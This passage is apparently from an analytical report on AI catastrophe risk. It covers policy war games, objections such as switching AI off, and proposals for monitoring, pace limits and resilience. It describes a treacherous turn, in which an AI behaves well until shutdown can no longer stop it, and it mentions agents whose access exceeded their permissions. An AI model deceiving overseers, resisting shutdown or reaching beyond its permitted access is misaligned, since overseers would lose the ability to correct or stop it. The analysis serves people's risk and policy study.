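The game began after the agents had acquired the ability and opportunity to spread, so it assumed the hardest part of the argument and is no evidence for it. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the designers had already placed the agents almost everywhere. The missing lists and plans are better evidence because they concern the present world. Experienced officials could not say how the United States would shut down its robots, which would be just as much of a problem if the attacker were a foreign army.

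Players identified some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. A government could prepare these steps in advance without first settling debates about AI.

Players in other games faced related problems. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet members. International negotiation was too slow for the crisis, and governments depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 players about a virus designed with AI. Players wanted early warning above all. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd,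 Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had.

In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a war game it ran in which members of Congress played against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. The agent attacked logistics software that nobody was defending. This is a small example of a machine finding a gap in its opponents' plans, though people have long attacked supply lines.

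### Switching it off

People can usually switch a computer off, which is the most common objection to these concerns. Sienicki and Sienicki call shutdown a practical and effective safeguard for a model running on known machines. It works if people notice the danger in time, know which machines to stop, and can stop them without causing greater harm.

A runaway process may involve many machines, companies and countries, and stopping one copy of a program leaves the others running. Stopping all of them doesn't undo what they have already done, such as sending a pathogen's design to somebody with a laboratory. Even if the off switch works perfectly, people may have no acceptable way to carry on without the AI. For example, if a hospital has dismissed the staff who scheduled operations, its managers may hesitate to turn off the AI that replaced them, even though they still have the authority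 to do so.

Managers can keep that choice open by retaining staff who know the old procedure and having them practise it. Engineers can also set automatic limits that stop a system before anyone understands what is wrong, like the one that paused trading in Chicago for five seconds during the flash crash. The largest AI models need so many specialised chips that they can't run on an ordinary office computer, so the machines running them are easier to find than films suggest.

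The hard case is a treacherous turn, in which a system that understood the off switch would behave well until the switch could no longer stop it. Years without needing the switch would therefore be poor evidence that it worked. The objection that people could simply turn the system off is strong for accidents and for agents that reveal themselves early, but weak for a patient and capable adversary.

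### Intelligence without resources

A second objection is that intelligence alone doesn't give a system power. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that superhuman thinking alone doesn't establish an existential danger. What a system can do also depends on its freedom to act, its tools and money, the decisions people let it make, and its ability to coordinate with people or other systems.

People are giving AI systems this access, and companies have a commercial reason to do so, since an assistant that can send payments is more useful than one that can only recommend them. A system without any access can still affect the world through people who follow its advice. A system's formal permissions may also differ from what it can actually reach, as happened with the agents in the shared software store in July.

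The objection is right about a model in isolation but increasingly wrong about how people use models. It does point to something people can control, which is what a system is allowed to do. A company may be unable to tell whether its system has the right goals, but it can decide whether the system may move money without a second signature.

### Defenders have AI too

Defenders will also have capable AI systems. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends AI that watches constantly for new attacks and weaknesses and repairs the weaknesses before an enemy can use them. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of what strategists expected, though AI is likely to change each of the three characteristics that limited them.

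Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace in largely digital fields, since both can move at the speed of AI. But even in these fields, defence often has to wait for people. An AI may write a repair for a hospital's software in a minute, but the hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its machines. Defenders have to reach every hospital, because an attacker needs only one that hasn't installed the repair. CSIS wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within months, which would be hard for a small town's water company.

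The gap is wider in biology, because a virus spreads by itself and a vaccine doesn't. Take an invented outbreak that starts with 100 cases and doubles every week. If scientists need four weeks to design a vaccine, and factories and clinics need another sixteen to make and deliver it, cases reach

$100 \times 2^{20} \approx 105 \text{ million}$

If AI cuts the design time to almost nothing, cases still reach $100 \times 2^{16}$, or about 6.6 million. AI would have saved a great many lives, but even faster design could not lower the number further, because the remaining sixteen weeks depend on vats, glass bottles and nurses. These totals are too high, since real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home or become immune, but the sixteen-week delay would still occur.

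Defenders can shorten this delay by building factories beforehand. Measures that work against many diseases, such as clean indoor air and good masks, also help before anyone has identified the virus. The objection that defenders have AI too is therefore reasonable in fields where defence is mostly thinking, but in other fields it is reasonable only if someone has already paid for the necessary facilities and equipment.

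### Institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a careful case that people will have time to respond. They consider AI a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect its effects to come only as fast as people and organisations change, which depends on much more than what the best model can do. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will soon remake society and the view that existing institutions are good enough.

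They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a machine can check and its performance on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Results from the past year support this, since AI has proved famous conjectures while reviewers rejected both research papers that agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues. If most important work is open-ended, test scores could rise rapidly while hospitals, courts and government offices change slowly.

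Even if change is slow, they call for institutional reform and regard societal resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI risks. Unlike attempts to control the technology itself, resilience still helps if somebody breaks the rules or steals a model.

Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as institutions learned from failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote an older version of the hope that AI systems will fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that could cause extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. They compare waiting for such failures to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. The comparison is unfair to people who want to learn from small failures, several of which have already happened with AI. But people don't automatically learn from them. OpenAI's staff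 saw the message board in June 2026 and still let the test continue.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are persuasive about harms that arise as people adopt AI, but slow adoption offers little protection against an agent inside an AI company or an attacker with a stolen model. Resilience helps in those cases too, if people can recover from the damage. Under MIRI's assumptions they couldn't, so MIRI wants an aggressive policy response before anyone builds superintelligence. War games can't settle this disagreement, which is largely about whether a system far beyond human ability is coming soon.

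### Preparing for a harm nobody can name

Chan and colleagues propose measures that don't depend on knowing which catastrophe to expect. They argue that governments have to prepare them in advance because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

AI companies use their newest systems internally first, and present reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what to report. To make it more visible, Chan and colleagues first suggest that companies report standard figures to governments and auditors, such as the share of research that AI does, how fast efficiency is improving, and any incidents with internal systems. Independent inspectors could also test systems before companies use them internally, or work permanently inside the companies, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power stations.

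Governments could also limit the pace of AI development by letting a company expand automated research only if it has good monitoring, or by capping how much capability may increase within a given period. Data-centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research jobs, and the riskiest systems could run on networks with no outside connection. If companies or countries agreed to slow down, each would want proof that its rivals were doing the same, so Chan and colleagues recommend developing verification methods now.

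Emergency plans would cover cases such as a loss of control, mass unemployment or an international crisis. In the Robot Insurgency game, a plan could at least have included the list of machines that players asked for. In the inequality, visibility shortens the time people take to notice a harm, emergency plans shorten the time they take to decide and act, and a limit on pace may lengthen the time before the harm happens.

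These measures have drawbacks. If AI would otherwise have found a cure for a disease in 2030, a two-year delay means two more years of deaths from it. Inspectors need access to trade secrets, which could make those secrets easier for spies to steal, and paperwork may burden small companies much more than large ones. A limit in one country could also let a less careful rival take the lead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the harm from delayed progress and suggest applying the strictest rules only to companies with the most capable research systems.

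Governments could also abuse these powers. For example, Chan and colleagues describe a government slowing research at every company except one it favours. A shutdown switch in every robot would be useful to a dictator during a protest, or to a hacker at any time, and players in the RAND games raised concerns about security and civil rights. The problem is most extreme in Bostrom's discussion of black balls, because reliably preventing anyone from making a bomb at home could require constant surveillance of every household. A state capable of that might itself cause the kind of permanent catastrophe the surveillance was supposed to prevent.

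Chan and colleagues therefore want safeguards on the government's own use of AI, including public information about how its systems are supposed to behave. They also want citizens to have enough access to AI to detect and challenge abuse. Dividing the powers would also help. For example, a regulator could order a pause, but a court would have to approve any extension beyond a few days. This would slow some decisions in a real emergency. The delay is worth accepting for longer pauses, but perhaps not for the first hour.

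Resilience raises fewer of these worries because it doesn't require anybody to control AI research. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backups, alternative communications and replacement capacity for essential services. The backups have to be separate from one another. Three checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1 per cent if they were independent, but could all miss the same 10 per cent if they relied on the same flawed model.

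Spare transformers, vaccine factories and trained staff also cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. A finance minister looking for savings will find them easy to cut, because nobody will notice the difference until they are needed.
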